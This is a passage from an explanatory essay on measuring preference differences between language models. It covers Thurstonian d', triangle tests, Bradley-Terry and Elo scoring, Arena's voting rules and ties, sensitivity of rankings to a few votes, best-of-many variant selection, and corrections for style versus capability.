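An exact calculation gives slightly different numbers for small tests. Christensen and Brockhoff's software also uses a normal approximation above 10,000 trials.

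The triangle test does so badly because the effects of a small difference nearly cancel out. B's extra salt makes it stand out more if it would already have seemed saltier than the other two samples, but less if it would have seemed less salty, because the salt then brings it closer to them. The net advantage is small and proportional to the square of d'. Halving d' therefore multiplies the number of trials needed by about 16 in a triangle or duo-trio test, compared with about four in a two-way choice.

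Triangle tests require modestly more trials than two-way choices when the difference is large. The variances in *Thurstonian Scaling for Sensory Discrimination Methods* imply that they take 2.6 times as many to measure a d' of about 1 to a given precision.

The figure of 42,600 depends on several assumptions that may not hold for language models, some of which may be badly wrong, including that the difference is spread evenly over all queries. GPT-4.5 could instead have won its 57 percent by being unmistakably better in 14 percent of queries, with raters guessing in the rest. Raters would then find the odd answer in about 43 percent of triangles (14 plus a third of 86), and about 160 triangles would be enough to detect the difference, half the number of preference votes needed. Running both tests could therefore show whether a new model is slightly better everywhere or much better occasionally,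 although a triangle test is impractical for detecting the diffuse improvement that Karpathy described.

Differences between people have the same effect as differences between queries. In Hosom's example, a third of people might be extremely sensitive to bitterness, a third average and a third almost unable to taste it. If their success rates in a two-way choice were 100, 76 and 50 percent, the group would average 75 percent, which gives a d' just under 1. In a triangle test the same group would average 58 percent, which gives a d' of about 1.9. So d' is the same across tests only if the people and the samples are fairly uniform. The speech-enhancement recordings were not uniform, so converting their pooled result to a single d' would be misleading.

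The calculation also assumes that raters agree about what is better. If a quarter of them liked the opposite qualities, their votes would cancel those of another quarter. A 57 percent win rate would then correspond to a d' of about 0.5, and 2,600 triangle tests would be enough. Because such disagreement hides part of the difference, a d' calculated from a win rate by assuming agreement is a minimum.

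The model also assumes that the products differ along a single dimension. The standard on d' from ASTM (2020), an American standards body, restricts the method to one sensory attribute with equal variance in both samples. Answers from language models differ in accuracy, tone, length and many other ways. A rater looking for the odd one out has to consider all these differences, including those unrelated to which model wrote the answer, while a rater asked only which answer is more accurate can ignore most of them. This puts the triangle test at an even greater disadvantage than the table suggests.

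With only two models, nobody can check this assumption from the votes, because some value of d' fits any win rate. With more models, researchers can test whether one score per model accounts for all the pairwise results. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) did this with people's votes on language models. A single scale fitted the top nine models well. With 21 models, about 60 percent of the samples deviated from it by more than the test's threshold, compared with about 10 percent for the smallest sets. A single scale may therefore be a fair approximation for a few leading models, but not for a large and varied collection.

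Finally, the calculation assumes that a third sample doesn't make the task more confusing. *Reconsidering the Specified Tetrad Test* (2013) notes that extra samples have added noise in practice, which makes tests less sensitive than theory predicts. Three long answers are surely harder to keep in mind than three food samples.

### Does failing a triangle test make preferences noise?

One could argue that votes in a preference poll are noise if the raters did no better than chance at picking the odd one out among the answers, because people who can't tell two models apart have no real preference between them.

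The weakest step in the argument is the inference from a chance result to "can't tell them apart". If d' is 0.25, a triangle test with 1,000 trials will fail to reach significance about nine times in ten, whereas 1,000 votes will almost always reveal a preference. A nonsignificant triangle test can rule out a large difference, but a d' of 0.25 is far too small to detect reliably with any triangle test a company is likely to run.

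The claim that people who can't tell two things apart have no real preference has a long history in market research. *Measuring Simple Preferences*, a 1985 Marketing Science Institute working paper, attributes such people's choices to chance. This is correct if d' is zero for everything that could influence the vote. Neither model could then have a lasting advantage in a blind test. But people who fail a particular test may still have a real preference, and experiments with water show why.

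In *Preference can be more powerful than detection of oddity* (1992), people received two samples of distilled water and one of tap water. They chose the tap water as their favourite more consistently than they identified it as the odd one. If noticing were all or nothing, preferences should be less consistent than oddity judgments, because people who noticed nothing would choose a favourite at random, and people who did notice could still disagree about which water was nicer.

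*Preference gives more consistent judgments than oddity* (Geelhoed, MacRae and Ennis, 1994) repeated the experiment with additional conditions. In two of them, the preference question had the same decision structure as the triangle test, and the advantage of preference disappeared. People had done better with preference because choosing a favourite is usually a directed question, not because they were more sensitive when judging by liking. In the best-fitting model, everyone had the same sensitivity (d'), and 25 percent of people preferred distilled water.

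Some studies rely on the faulty argument without stating it. Loustau and colleagues counted preferences only from tasters who had picked out the odd vegetable. If every taster had a d' of 1, this rule would discard 58 percent of them, even though they were as sensitive as the rest.

When raters compare text, "noise" in the argument has to mean variation in their preferences that doesn't reflect a difference between the models. A rater might compare two answers from the same model and prefer one because the other contains a mistake. That is a real judgment about the answers, but it carries no information about a difference between models.

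At a win rate of 57 percent, a single vote is only slightly more informative than a coin toss. A stated preference also doesn't show that the person noticed a difference. According to *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing* (2015), relatively few consumers choose "no preference" even when the two samples are supposed to be identical. But over hundreds of votes, chance errors average out and a consistent advantage remains. If a blind vote with enough prompts shows a significant preference and a triangle test shows no difference, the vote is the better evidence, and the triangle test was most likely too small.

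### Thresholds and Weber's law

A d' of 0.25 is below the usual threshold of perception, but that threshold is a convention. *A review of human sensory dynamics* explains that the chance of detecting something rises smoothly with its strength, and researchers pick a point on that curve as the threshold, generally between 65 and 80 percent. In a two-way choice they often use 75 percent, halfway between guessing and perfect accuracy, which corresponds to a d' of 0.954. People are still right more often than chance below the threshold, and they still make mistakes above it.

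The difference that reaches the threshold, also called the just-noticeable difference, usually depends on the starting point. In the nineteenth century Ernst Weber found that the extra weight people needed to notice a change was proportional to the weight they were already holding. Someone who can just tell 100 grams from 105 will need about 50 extra grams to notice a change from a kilogram. This is Weber's law, and the constant proportion, here 5 percent, is the Weber fraction. The law holds approximately for many senses. Frijters's results for smells fit it, since d' depended on the ratio of the two concentrations. According to his lines, doubling the concentration added a little over 1 to d', whatever the starting concentration.

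Weber's law requires stimuli that can be measured on a physical scale, such as weight, concentration or number of dots. *Effects of perceptual variables on numerosity comparison in 5–6-year-olds and adults* found the smallest change in number that gave 75 percent correct answers and divided it by the standard number. Thurstone was dissatisfied with this dependence on a physical scale. In *A Mental Unit of Measurement* he called the just-noticeable difference an "ambiguous physical unit" and proposed a purely mental unit instead. His approach allows researchers to calculate a d' between two poems, or two language models, without first measuring either on a physical scale.

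### A threshold for capability

A Weber fraction for capability would be a rule such as "users notice when a model gets 10 percent better." The first difficulty is deciding what the 10 percent would measure. Training computation is a physical quantity, but two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in capability. Benchmark scores are closer to what people mean by capability, but they don't form a single scale. For example, whether GPT-4.5 or o3-mini scores higher depends on the test.

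Choosing one benchmark doesn't solve the problem, as the faultless judge from the GPT-4.5 example shows. With that judge, the better model's win rate rises by only one point for every two points of accuracy it leads by, so it must lead by 50 percentage points to win 75 percent of the time. GPT-4.5's 18-point lead over GPT-4o on GPQA would count as below threshold, even though the judge never makes a mistake, because the models are both right or both wrong on most questions. The curve in this case reflects the questions rather than the limits of perception.

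This judge does not follow Weber's law either. An improvement from 50 to 55 percent accuracy and one from 90 to 95 percent both give a win rate of 52.5 percent, although the second halves the number of errors. But a real user who trusts a model because it makes few errors may find each remaining error more noticeable, or may stop checking and notice none.

The threshold also depends on the prompt. If both models always answer a question correctly, people can't notice any further gain in capability from it. On a question near the limit of the weaker model's ability, a small gain may turn a useless answer into a useful one. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that some mixtures of prompts bring out differences in quality and produce larger preference margins, while open-ended prompts shrink the margins and require more judgments. It also proves that when the signal is diffuse,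 no way of allocating judgments among the prompts will reduce the number needed. A developer could therefore make the same upgrade obvious or imperceptible by choosing the prompts.

A threshold does make sense for something narrower, such as factual errors, because they can be counted. A research team could take correct answers to a fixed set of prompts, plant one, two, four or eight factual errors in copies of them, and ask raters which version is more accurate. The team could then find how many errors it takes for raters to choose correctly 75 percent of the time, and whether an extra error is harder to notice in an answer that already has several, as Weber's law would predict.

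The same experiment could measure the effect of style. If the flawed version were also better written, raters might split evenly when it contained two more errors than the plain one. Psychologists call this the point of subjective equality. It would show how many errors the better writing offsets for those raters and prompts.

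## What many pairwise votes can and cannot resolve

Suppose people prefer model A to model B in 52.9 percent of blind comparisons. This is a d' of only about 0.10, so nobody could reliably notice the difference from their own use. Someone who compared the two models 20 times would choose A 10 or 11 times on average. But if 101 people each cast one independent vote, A wins the majority 72 percent of the time. With 1,001 voters this rises to 97 percent, and with 10,001 voters, A practically always wins. The Marquis de Condorcet made the same argument about juries in 1785.

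The best argument for crowd voting is that it can detect a difference between models even when voters lean only very slightly in the same direction, because errors unrelated to the models cancel out over many votes. The voters don't need to be perceptive or able to explain their choices. Voting also doesn't require an answer key, so it can cover humour, tone and advice as well as questions with a known solution.

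### From votes to scores

The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns pairwise votes into one score per competitor. Each language model has a positive strength *s*, and the chance that A beats B is

P = *s*_A / (*s*_A + *s*_B)

With strengths of 3 and 2, A wins 60 percent of the time. Only the ratio matters. The Elo scale, familiar from chess, takes the logarithm of the strengths, so that ratios become differences between ratings *R*:

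P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*R*_A − *R*_B)/400))

A rating gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, or a win rate of 91 percent. The curve that converts rating gaps to win rates is almost the same as Thurstone's, so each gap also has an approximate d'. The last column below gives the number of votes needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap in a one-sided test at the 5 percent level. These counts apply when voters compare the two models directly and nobody votes for a tie.

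| Rating gap | Win rate | d' | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% | 0.03 | 30,000 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 0.10 | 1,900 |
| 49 | 57.0% | 0.25 | 310 |
| 200 | 76.0% | 1.0 | 21 |

For small gaps, each point adds about 0.14 percentage points to the win rate.

The model can also compare competitors that have never met. If A beats B 60 percent of the time and B beats C 60 percent of the time, the odds multiply (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25), and A should beat C 69 percent of the time. Large leaderboards depend on this. With 427 AI models, there are 90,951 possible pairs, so even nine million votes would average only about 100 per pair.

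A computer fits the scores by finding the values that make the recorded votes most probable. With these values, each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number. A win over a much weaker model therefore barely raises a model's score, because that win was already likely, but a loss to one lowers the score considerably.

Chess federations instead update ratings after every game. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) point out in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that a running score adapts when a player improves but never converges. Fitting all the votes at once converges on the true scores if fixed true scores exist, so it suits a language model that stays the same after release.

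### How Arena collects votes

The best-known leaderboard of this kind began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. The site reveals both models' names after each vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking. People may vote as often as they like, and the site draws a new pair of models after each vote. Some models are unreleased and appear under codenames. Arena sells evaluations to businesses and AI developers, so some of its customers are companies whose models it ranks.

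Arena estimates Bradley-Terry scores from the votes using logistic regression, the standard method. The regression can include other features of a comparison, such as the length of the answers. This correction is called style control, and the next section covers it. LMArena has published the code, which also reweights the data so that it scores models with few votes fairly.

Arena's rules for counting votes change over time. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in September 2025 the site began to remove votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns. In May 2026 it began to count votes from chats that start with a single model, 10 percent of which Arena had been turning into comparisons between two random models. These votes came with longer and harder prompts and showed two new biases, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the company whose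 model the person had already been talking to. Arena added a term for each bias to the regression.

### The top of the leaderboard in late 2026

By November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) had counted 9,241,799 votes on text models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, 7 more than Gemini 4 Argon and 34 more than the fifteenth-place model. With a 34-point lead, Carbon would be expected to beat the fifteenth-place model only 55 percent of the time.

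Arena also publishes confidence intervals. The figures below are from about the same time.

| Model | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1 to 3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1 to 3 |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1 to 8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3 to 10 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 1504 ± 4 | 45,469 | 3 to 10 |

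If the errors in two scores are independent, the margin of error on the gap between them is the square root of the sum of the squares of their margins of error. Carbon therefore leads Argon by 4 ± 11 points, and its expected win rate against Argon is between 49 and 52 percent. The votes can't show which model people prefer. Detecting a true gap of 4 points would take about 47,000 decisive head-to-head votes, eleven times as many as Carbon has received against all its opponents.

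The rank spread is the range of places a model could hold given all the models' intervals. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, and its worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval has an upper end above its own lower end. Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. This rule is cautious enough to tie models whose intervals don't overlap. Argon, for example, leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 15 ± 8 points, but the two count as tied because both could be third. Some caution is sensible when a table allows tens of thousands of comparisons, but for a single comparison chosen in advance, the interval on the gap between the two models is more informative.

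The leaderboard also gives a better comparison than Karpathy's five prompts could. GPT-4.5 scores 1445 ± 6 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o scores 1443 ± 3. The gap of 2 ± 7 points puts GPT-4.5's expected win rate between 49 and 51 percent, so Arena's voters have almost no preference between them on average. The original GPT-4o from May 2024 scores only 1346, so GPT-4.5 should beat it 64 percent of the time. Whether people prefer GPT-4.5 to "GPT-4o" therefore depends on the version. GPT-4o's rise of almost 100 points in ten months also fits Lambert's guess that OpenAI had kept refining the smaller model, although the March version came out a month after the poll.

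### Ties and the "no preference" option

Arena lets people vote for a tie and counts it as half a win for each model. It also publishes a version of the table without ties, which includes 15,792 of Argon's 20,779 votes, so about 24 percent of Argon's comparisons were ties.

Counting ties as half wins pulls every win rate towards 50 percent. If A wins 42 percent of votes, B wins 34 percent and the rest are ties, A's win rate is 54 percent with ties and 55.3 percent without. Small rating gaps shrink by the share of ties, here about a quarter. Argon's lead over Muse Wonder is 11 points in the main table and 14 without ties. Large gaps can change more. The gap between Carbon and the original GPT-4 grows from 238 points to 348 when ties are dropped, which raises Carbon's predicted win rate from 80 to 88 percent. A rating gap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the site treats ties.

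Researchers disagree about whether to offer such an option. Critics object that cautious people use it more than confident people do, and that few people choose it even when the samples are supposed to be identical.

*The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* (2017), by contrast, argues against forcing people to choose. In its model, a person chooses the second option if the difference between two impressions is above one limit, chooses the first if it is below another, and is undecided in between. When forced to choose, undecided people guess, often by habit, such as picking whatever came first. The data then mix what people perceived with how they guess, and no analysis can fully separate the two. In the paper's simulations, adding a third response option gave more accurate estimates.

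A guessing habit is less harmful than this suggests when comparing two language models. If the site assigns the left and right positions at random, people who always click left when unsure will help both models equally. But forced choice hides how many people were unsure. A 57 percent win rate can mean that one model was clearly better in 14 percent of comparisons and people guessed on the rest, or that people had firm preferences that split 57 to 43. If people could also vote for a tie, the first case would ideally produce 14 percent wins, no losses and 86 percent ties.

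Offering a "no preference" option need not make votes less sensitive. Suppose people choose it for the 24 percent of comparisons in which the two answers seem closest. In Thurstone's model, a test that ignores these ties then needs about 17 percent fewer votes in total, including the ties, to detect a small difference between models than a test that forces a choice. Forced votes on the closest pairs are almost random, so they add more noise than information. This advantage disappears if people choose "no preference" to avoid reading the answers.

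Arena now mixes the two formats. When it turns an ordinary chat into a comparison, it uses only the votes that choose one answer. These votes are biased towards the left-hand answer. Arena doesn't give a cause, but the indecision model would predict this bias if unsure people tend to click left.

The case for a third option seems stronger for preference votes, provided that they include control pairs in which both responses come from the same model.

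### Errors that don't average out

The vote counts above assume independent votes, but votes by the same person are correlated because they reflect the same tastes. A standard correction divides the number of votes by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of votes per person and ρ is the correlation between votes by the same person. If 1,000 people cast 20 votes each and ρ is 0.05, their 20,000 votes carry as much information as about 10,000 independent ones. However often these 1,000 people vote, they can never provide more information than 20,000 independent votes. Similar prompts have the same effect, so votes on a thousand variants of one riddle provide less information about a model's abilities than votes on a thousand unrelated prompts.

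More votes also can't correct for who votes and what they ask. If visitors to a voting site like jokes more than the general public does, collecting more of their votes measures their taste more precisely but doesn't improve the estimate of the public's. Arena warned that scores would shift slightly when it added votes from ordinary chats, even though the models had not changed.

A single score per model can't represent circular preferences. Suppose one third of voters rank three models A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of voters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If each pair meets equally often, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three models the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. Each prediction is wrong by about 17 percentage points, and more votes only make the equal scores more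 precise. As noted earlier, a single scale fitted the top nine models well, which suggests that such cycles are not a major problem among the leaders, but a single scale fitted larger collections less well.

Groups of voters with opposite preferences are probably a more common problem. If half of all voters choose A 76 percent of the time and the other half choose B 76 percent of the time, the rating gap is zero, the same as if everyone chose at random. The near-tie between GPT-4.5 and the later GPT-4o could come from opposite preferences or from random choices. Arena's votes are badly suited to distinguishing the two, because normally only the person who typed the prompt judges that pair of answers.

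### Twenty-five opinions on the same pair

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 31,250 judgments of answers to real prompts with no single right answer, such as requests for a motto or a metaphor. Each item received 25 independent judgments, which were either ratings of a single answer or choices between two. They measured disagreement about each pair by the entropy of the judgments, which is zero when everyone gives the same judgment and highest when the judgments are spread evenly. With two options, a 13 to 12 split has an entropy of almost 1 bit and a 20 to 5 split has 0.72 bits.

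The average entropy was high, but it varied widely between pairs. That variation helps to distinguish disagreement from failure to notice a difference. If 25 people vote by tossing coins, each answer will get between 8 and 17 votes about 96 percent of the time, and a split of 20 to 5 or wider will occur only about once in 250 pairs. Many lopsided splits in a set of pairs therefore show that people noticed differences between the answers. This can be true even if the two models tie overall, because each may clearly win on half of the prompts.

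An even split on one pair is ambiguous. Jiang and colleagues attribute such splits to differences in personal taste between answers of similar quality, which is plausible for a poem or a motto, but 25 people who saw no difference and guessed would produce the same split. Asking the same people again a week later would help separate the two explanations, because guessers would repeat their choice about half the time, while people with firm tastes would nearly always repeat it. Researchers could also check whether the people who chose the shorter answer in one pair did so in others.

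Raters are more likely to miss differences between models than one might expect, because the study found that different models often give similar answers. The researchers generated 50 answers per prompt from each of 25 models and measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. When they asked all 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers were versions of "time is a river" and a smaller group compared time to a weaver. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page. A rater who compares two river metaphors may have little reason to prefer either. A rater who prefers the weaver has a real preference, but it is hardly a preference for the model, since the same model might have written about a river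 on another attempt. A program computed the similarity scores, though, and people may notice differences in rhythm or wording that it misses.

### How few votes can change the leader

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. Testing every possible set of votes would take far too long, so they used a linear approximation to estimate how much each vote affected the gap between two models' scores, removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores exactly. Every change they report is therefore real, but the method can miss smaller sets of votes that would also change the top-ranked model.

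In an older Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing just two moved GPT-4-1106-preview above GPT-4-0125-preview, another version of the same model. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a far weaker model (ranked 43rd and 45th), the kind of surprising loss that lowers a Bradley-Terry score most. Removing three votes changed the top five.

The result is less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers picked the two most damaging votes. Removing two at random would almost never change the order, and the leaders' scores were so close that their order meant little anyway. Basketball results are still meaningful even though removing 17 of 109,892 professional games was enough to swap the top two teams. It is more worrying that confidence intervals did not always reflect this sensitivity. In some datasets, one model was the sole leader even after allowing for the intervals,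 but removing a small fraction of votes ended its sole lead.

The ranking on MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions, was much harder to change. Moving the lead from GPT-4 to Claude-v1 required removing 92 of 3,355 human votes, or 2.7 percent. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's expert raters and well-designed questions may explain this. The experts can't be the whole explanation, because with model judges, changing the leader still required removing 1.7 percent of the votes on MT-bench, compared with 0.02 percent on Chatbot Arena prompts. The questions probably matter more, and so may having only six models to compare, which leaves more room for a clear gap at the top.

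Dishonest voting is a separate danger. Huang and colleagues cite research in which a few hundred planted votes, out of 1.7 million, could significantly change the top of the ranking. Arena has a filter for anomalous voters, but an attacker could try to evade it by voting normally most of the time.

### Choosing the best of many variants

A developer can also gain an advantage even when the votes are honest. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could privately test many variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, then release the one with the best score and withdraw the others. It found that one company had tested 27 variants. Even if all 27 were equally good, the one with the highest score would probably have been lucky.

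This effect grows with the margin of error. The highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants will, on average, score about two standard errors above its true value. With an interval of ±10 points, like Carbon's, its score would be about 10 points too high.

The paper's simulation gave a bonus of about 100 points for 20 variants. Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread and did not represent Arena's votes. Arena estimated a bonus of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in after release. An accompanying technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the simulation does not separate luck from real differences between variants, and that helping developers find their best model is one purpose of a benchmark.

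Arena is right about the luck. For luck alone to produce a 100-point gain among 20 equally good variants, the standard error would have to be more than 50 points, about ten times Carbon's. But 11 points is not negligible in such a crowded field. In late 2026, it exceeded the gap between first and second place and was enough to move a model from eleventh to fifth.

Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. Since September 2025, it has tagged any model it tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. If a model starts with 3,000 votes and an 11-point bonus, adding 2,000 unbiased votes to the same pool still leaves a bonus of 6 or 7 points. Scoring a released model only on votes cast after its release would eliminate the bonus.

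The two sides disagreed about other evidence too. The paper reported that submitting the same model twice could give substantially different scores. Arena correctly answered that the two scores, 1069 ± 27 and 1054 with a margin of about 20, differed by less than the expected error. The paper also reported a 112 percent gain from training on Arena data. Arena pointed out that this result came from Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts with answers scored by a model, so it doesn't show how much such training would help with human voters. On fairness, Arena said that any developer could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that larger companies tested more because they built more models.

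Selection is a harder problem when the variants really differ. If a developer tests 27 styles and releases the one people like best, its score will stay high however many new votes are collected, because people do prefer it. Arena considers this a benefit. Willison objected that the practice rewards developers for optimising for the leaderboard, and that withholding the other scores hides how good a company is at building useful models. An outsider who sees one score can't tell whether it came from a first attempt or the best of 27.

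## Whether the preferred model is the more capable one

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A leaderboard with millions of votes is very reliable, because another million votes would put the models in almost the same order. The order would be just as stable if visitors were simply voting for the longer answer. *What is LMArena actually measuring*, a forum essay, notes that the site's scores have risen steadily but that it is unclear what they measure, and suggests persuasiveness. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) summarises a more common criticism, that votes reward answers that seem helpful and only weakly reward factual correctness.

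Votes are a valid measure of capability if the model that wins more of them also gets more things right.

### Style and capability in one equation

Thurstone's model gives a single d' for the perceived difference between two models. That difference can be split in two. Let *c* be model A's advantage in capability, as far as raters perceive it. Let *s* be its advantage in style, meaning length, formatting, tone, confidence and anything else that can change while the correctness of the answer stays the same. Both are in units of d'. If they simply add up, the share of votes for A is

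P = Φ((*s* + *c*)/√2)

Suppose A is more capable than B (*c* = 0.25) but writes less attractively (*s* = −0.5). The sum is −0.25, so A gets Φ(−0.25/√2), or 43 percent, of the votes, and the weaker model gets 57 percent.

The votes determine only the sum of the capability and style differences. A sum of −0.25 could also come from two equally capable models with a style deficit of 0.25, or from a capability lead of 1.0 and a style deficit of 1.25. Ten million votes would give the sum to several decimal places but would not help distinguish these explanations.

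Separating the terms requires a comparison in which one of them is known. An editor could rewrite A's answers in B's style without changing their content. With style equal, A's capability advantage would make the rewritten answers beat B's 57 percent of the time. A's original answers would win only 36 percent of the time against the rewritten ones, because they have the same content in a less preferred style. The main difficulty is keeping the content the same, as it is when removing formatting for a triangle test.

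The equation simplifies in other ways too. A rater who spots a serious error may ignore style, in which case the terms don't add. Both terms also vary with the prompt. *c* includes only the part of the capability gap that raters notice, so it is close to zero if they can't check the answers.

### What the inference needs

To get from "people prefer A" to "A is more capable", one needs four premises.

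1. The preference is stable, so a new vote with new prompts and new raters would go the same way.
2. The raters judged the model and the kinds of task that the conclusion is about.
3. Better answers looked better to them.
4. No advantage in style, or in anything else they cared about, outweighed the difference in capability.

Karpathy's poll fails on stability, because five prompts are too few. The cases below had more data and mostly fail for other reasons.

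### Models that copied ChatGPT

In early 2023, developers were training small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and several reported that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024, first released in 2023). They trained GPT-2 and Meta's LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens (word pieces) of imitation data, mostly ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. In blind comparisons on 255 new prompts, about 70 crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

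The benchmark results were very different. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31 percent.

| Training | Smaller LLaMA (7B) | Larger LLaMA (13B) |
|---|---|---|
| None on ChatGPT's answers | 17% | 20% |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22% | 27% |

Broad imitation impressed the raters but made the models less accurate. Scores on tests of general knowledge, programming and school mathematics also improved little or fell. Imitation did work for a narrow task when the training examples closely matched it.

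The copies had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA also used one 13 percent of the time before the training and 81 percent after it. ChatGPT, when asked again, used one 83 percent of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 percent. In one example, a copy explained a machine-learning method in the same format as ChatGPT, with an overview, numbered points and a summary, but the explanation was completely wrong. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that raters without expertise or much time had missed such errors. On this account, the raters liked the copies' style and did not see the errors that would have counted against it.

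The 70 percent figure includes ties, so two identical models would also reach it if raters called 40 percent of pairs equal and split the rest evenly. The raters also saw different questions from those in the benchmarks, and the researchers had removed programming prompts because crowd workers couldn't judge them reliably. Some of the raters' approval was deserved, because the copies were much better than the original LLaMA at following instructions. The raters could also detect some differences in capability, since they gave higher ratings to copies built on larger models, which did better on the benchmarks. But they failed to see that more imitation data was not making the models more knowledgeable.

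A similar experiment in late 2026 found closer agreement. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each spent up to six days turning the same NVIDIA base model into an assistant. Visitors to a conference and a website then compared the assistants blind. The researchers also measured how much of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's own assistant each assistant had closed on 12 benchmarks. The share of the gap closed had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the visitors' ratings.

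The correlation varied widely between benchmarks. It was 0.77 for GPQA but only 0.10 for AIME, the mathematics competition. The assistant with the best AIME score, 67 percent against 22 percent for NVIDIA's, ranked eighth of ten with visitors. It had learned to reason at great length, and in 8.6 percent of its responses it hit the length limit before reaching an answer. Only 12 percent of the questions that the researchers could classify were about mathematics. Most visitors were asking the assistant to do something else, so their low rating was not a mistake about its mathematical ability.

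Presentation can also distort benchmark scores, so when votes and benchmarks disagree, the benchmark may be wrong. One assistant scored 2.3 percent on GPQA, a four-option test on which guessing would score 25 percent, because it left out the required final line in 1,504 of 1,584 answers. A human reader could have seen which option it had chosen.

The agents later had three more days to improve their assistants using the visitors' votes. Eight of the ten improved their rating relative to NVIDIA's assistant, but the changes in rating had no detectable relationship with the changes in benchmark progress. The correlation was −0.19, and with ten models it would need to be about 0.65 in either direction to rule out chance. The ranking at one time agreed fairly well with capability, but a rise in a model's rating did not indicate that it had become more capable.

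### Correcting for style

If style can be measured, votes can in principle separate the two terms of the equation. Chatbot Arena introduced such a correction in 2024. The method in Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, adds four features to the regression that produces the Bradley-Terry scores: an answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases. The chance that A beats B becomes

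P = σ(β_A − β_B + Σ γ_f × z_f)

Here β is each model's score after the correction, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. For each feature *f*, z_f is the difference between the two answers' values divided by the sum of those values, then rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. Dividing by the sum makes a 20-token gap count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The weight γ_f measures how strongly the feature is associated with winning.

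Length mattered most, with a weight of 0.249. Between two otherwise equal models, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56 percent of the time. The three formatting features had weights of 0.03 or less. After the correction, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Arena made the corrected ranking its default in May 2025.

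The regression uses variation from one prompt to the next to separate a model's style from its ability, since a model that always writes long answers has both in every vote. If A beats B more often on prompts where A writes more than usual, the regression attributes the extra wins to length. It then applies the same weight to every model and lowers the scores of those that usually write at length.

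This works only if length has nothing to do with quality once the models are held fixed. But an answer may be longer because it includes a step that the other one left out. If it wins because of that step, the regression would attribute the win to length and penalise every model that writes long answers. Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give the example of a written-out chain of reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. The method also assumes that a bold phrase has the same effect on every voter and every prompt, and it can't adjust for features that nobody measured. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) extends the method to emoji and positive tone, and warns that a positive tone may also go with better answers.

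A more basic objection is that clear presentation is part of what makes an answer useful. A cook needs a recipe in steps, and a person who asks for a poem is asking for style. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) had trained annotators score pieces of creative writing, and kept 1,800 pairs in which both pieces were correct and similar in length but at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better. The annotators' preferences in these pairs were based on style in the sense used here, so removing the style differences would have removed what they were judging.

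The objection is right about usefulness, but it doesn't show that the preferred model is more capable. A clearly laid out answer with a wrong dose in it is still wrong. The uncorrected votes are suited to judging which assistant is pleasant to use, but anyone who wants to know which one is right more often needs to know whether the correction makes the votes match accuracy more closely, which can be tested.

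*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) compares three rankings of the same 116 models with benchmarks that do not depend on votes. The rankings are based on about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site that works like Arena. One ranking is uncorrected, one is corrected for formatting, and one is also corrected for length, vocabulary and sentence structure. The Epoch Capabilities Index in the table combines many benchmarks into one score.

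| Benchmark | Models matched | Uncorrected | Formatting removed | All features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
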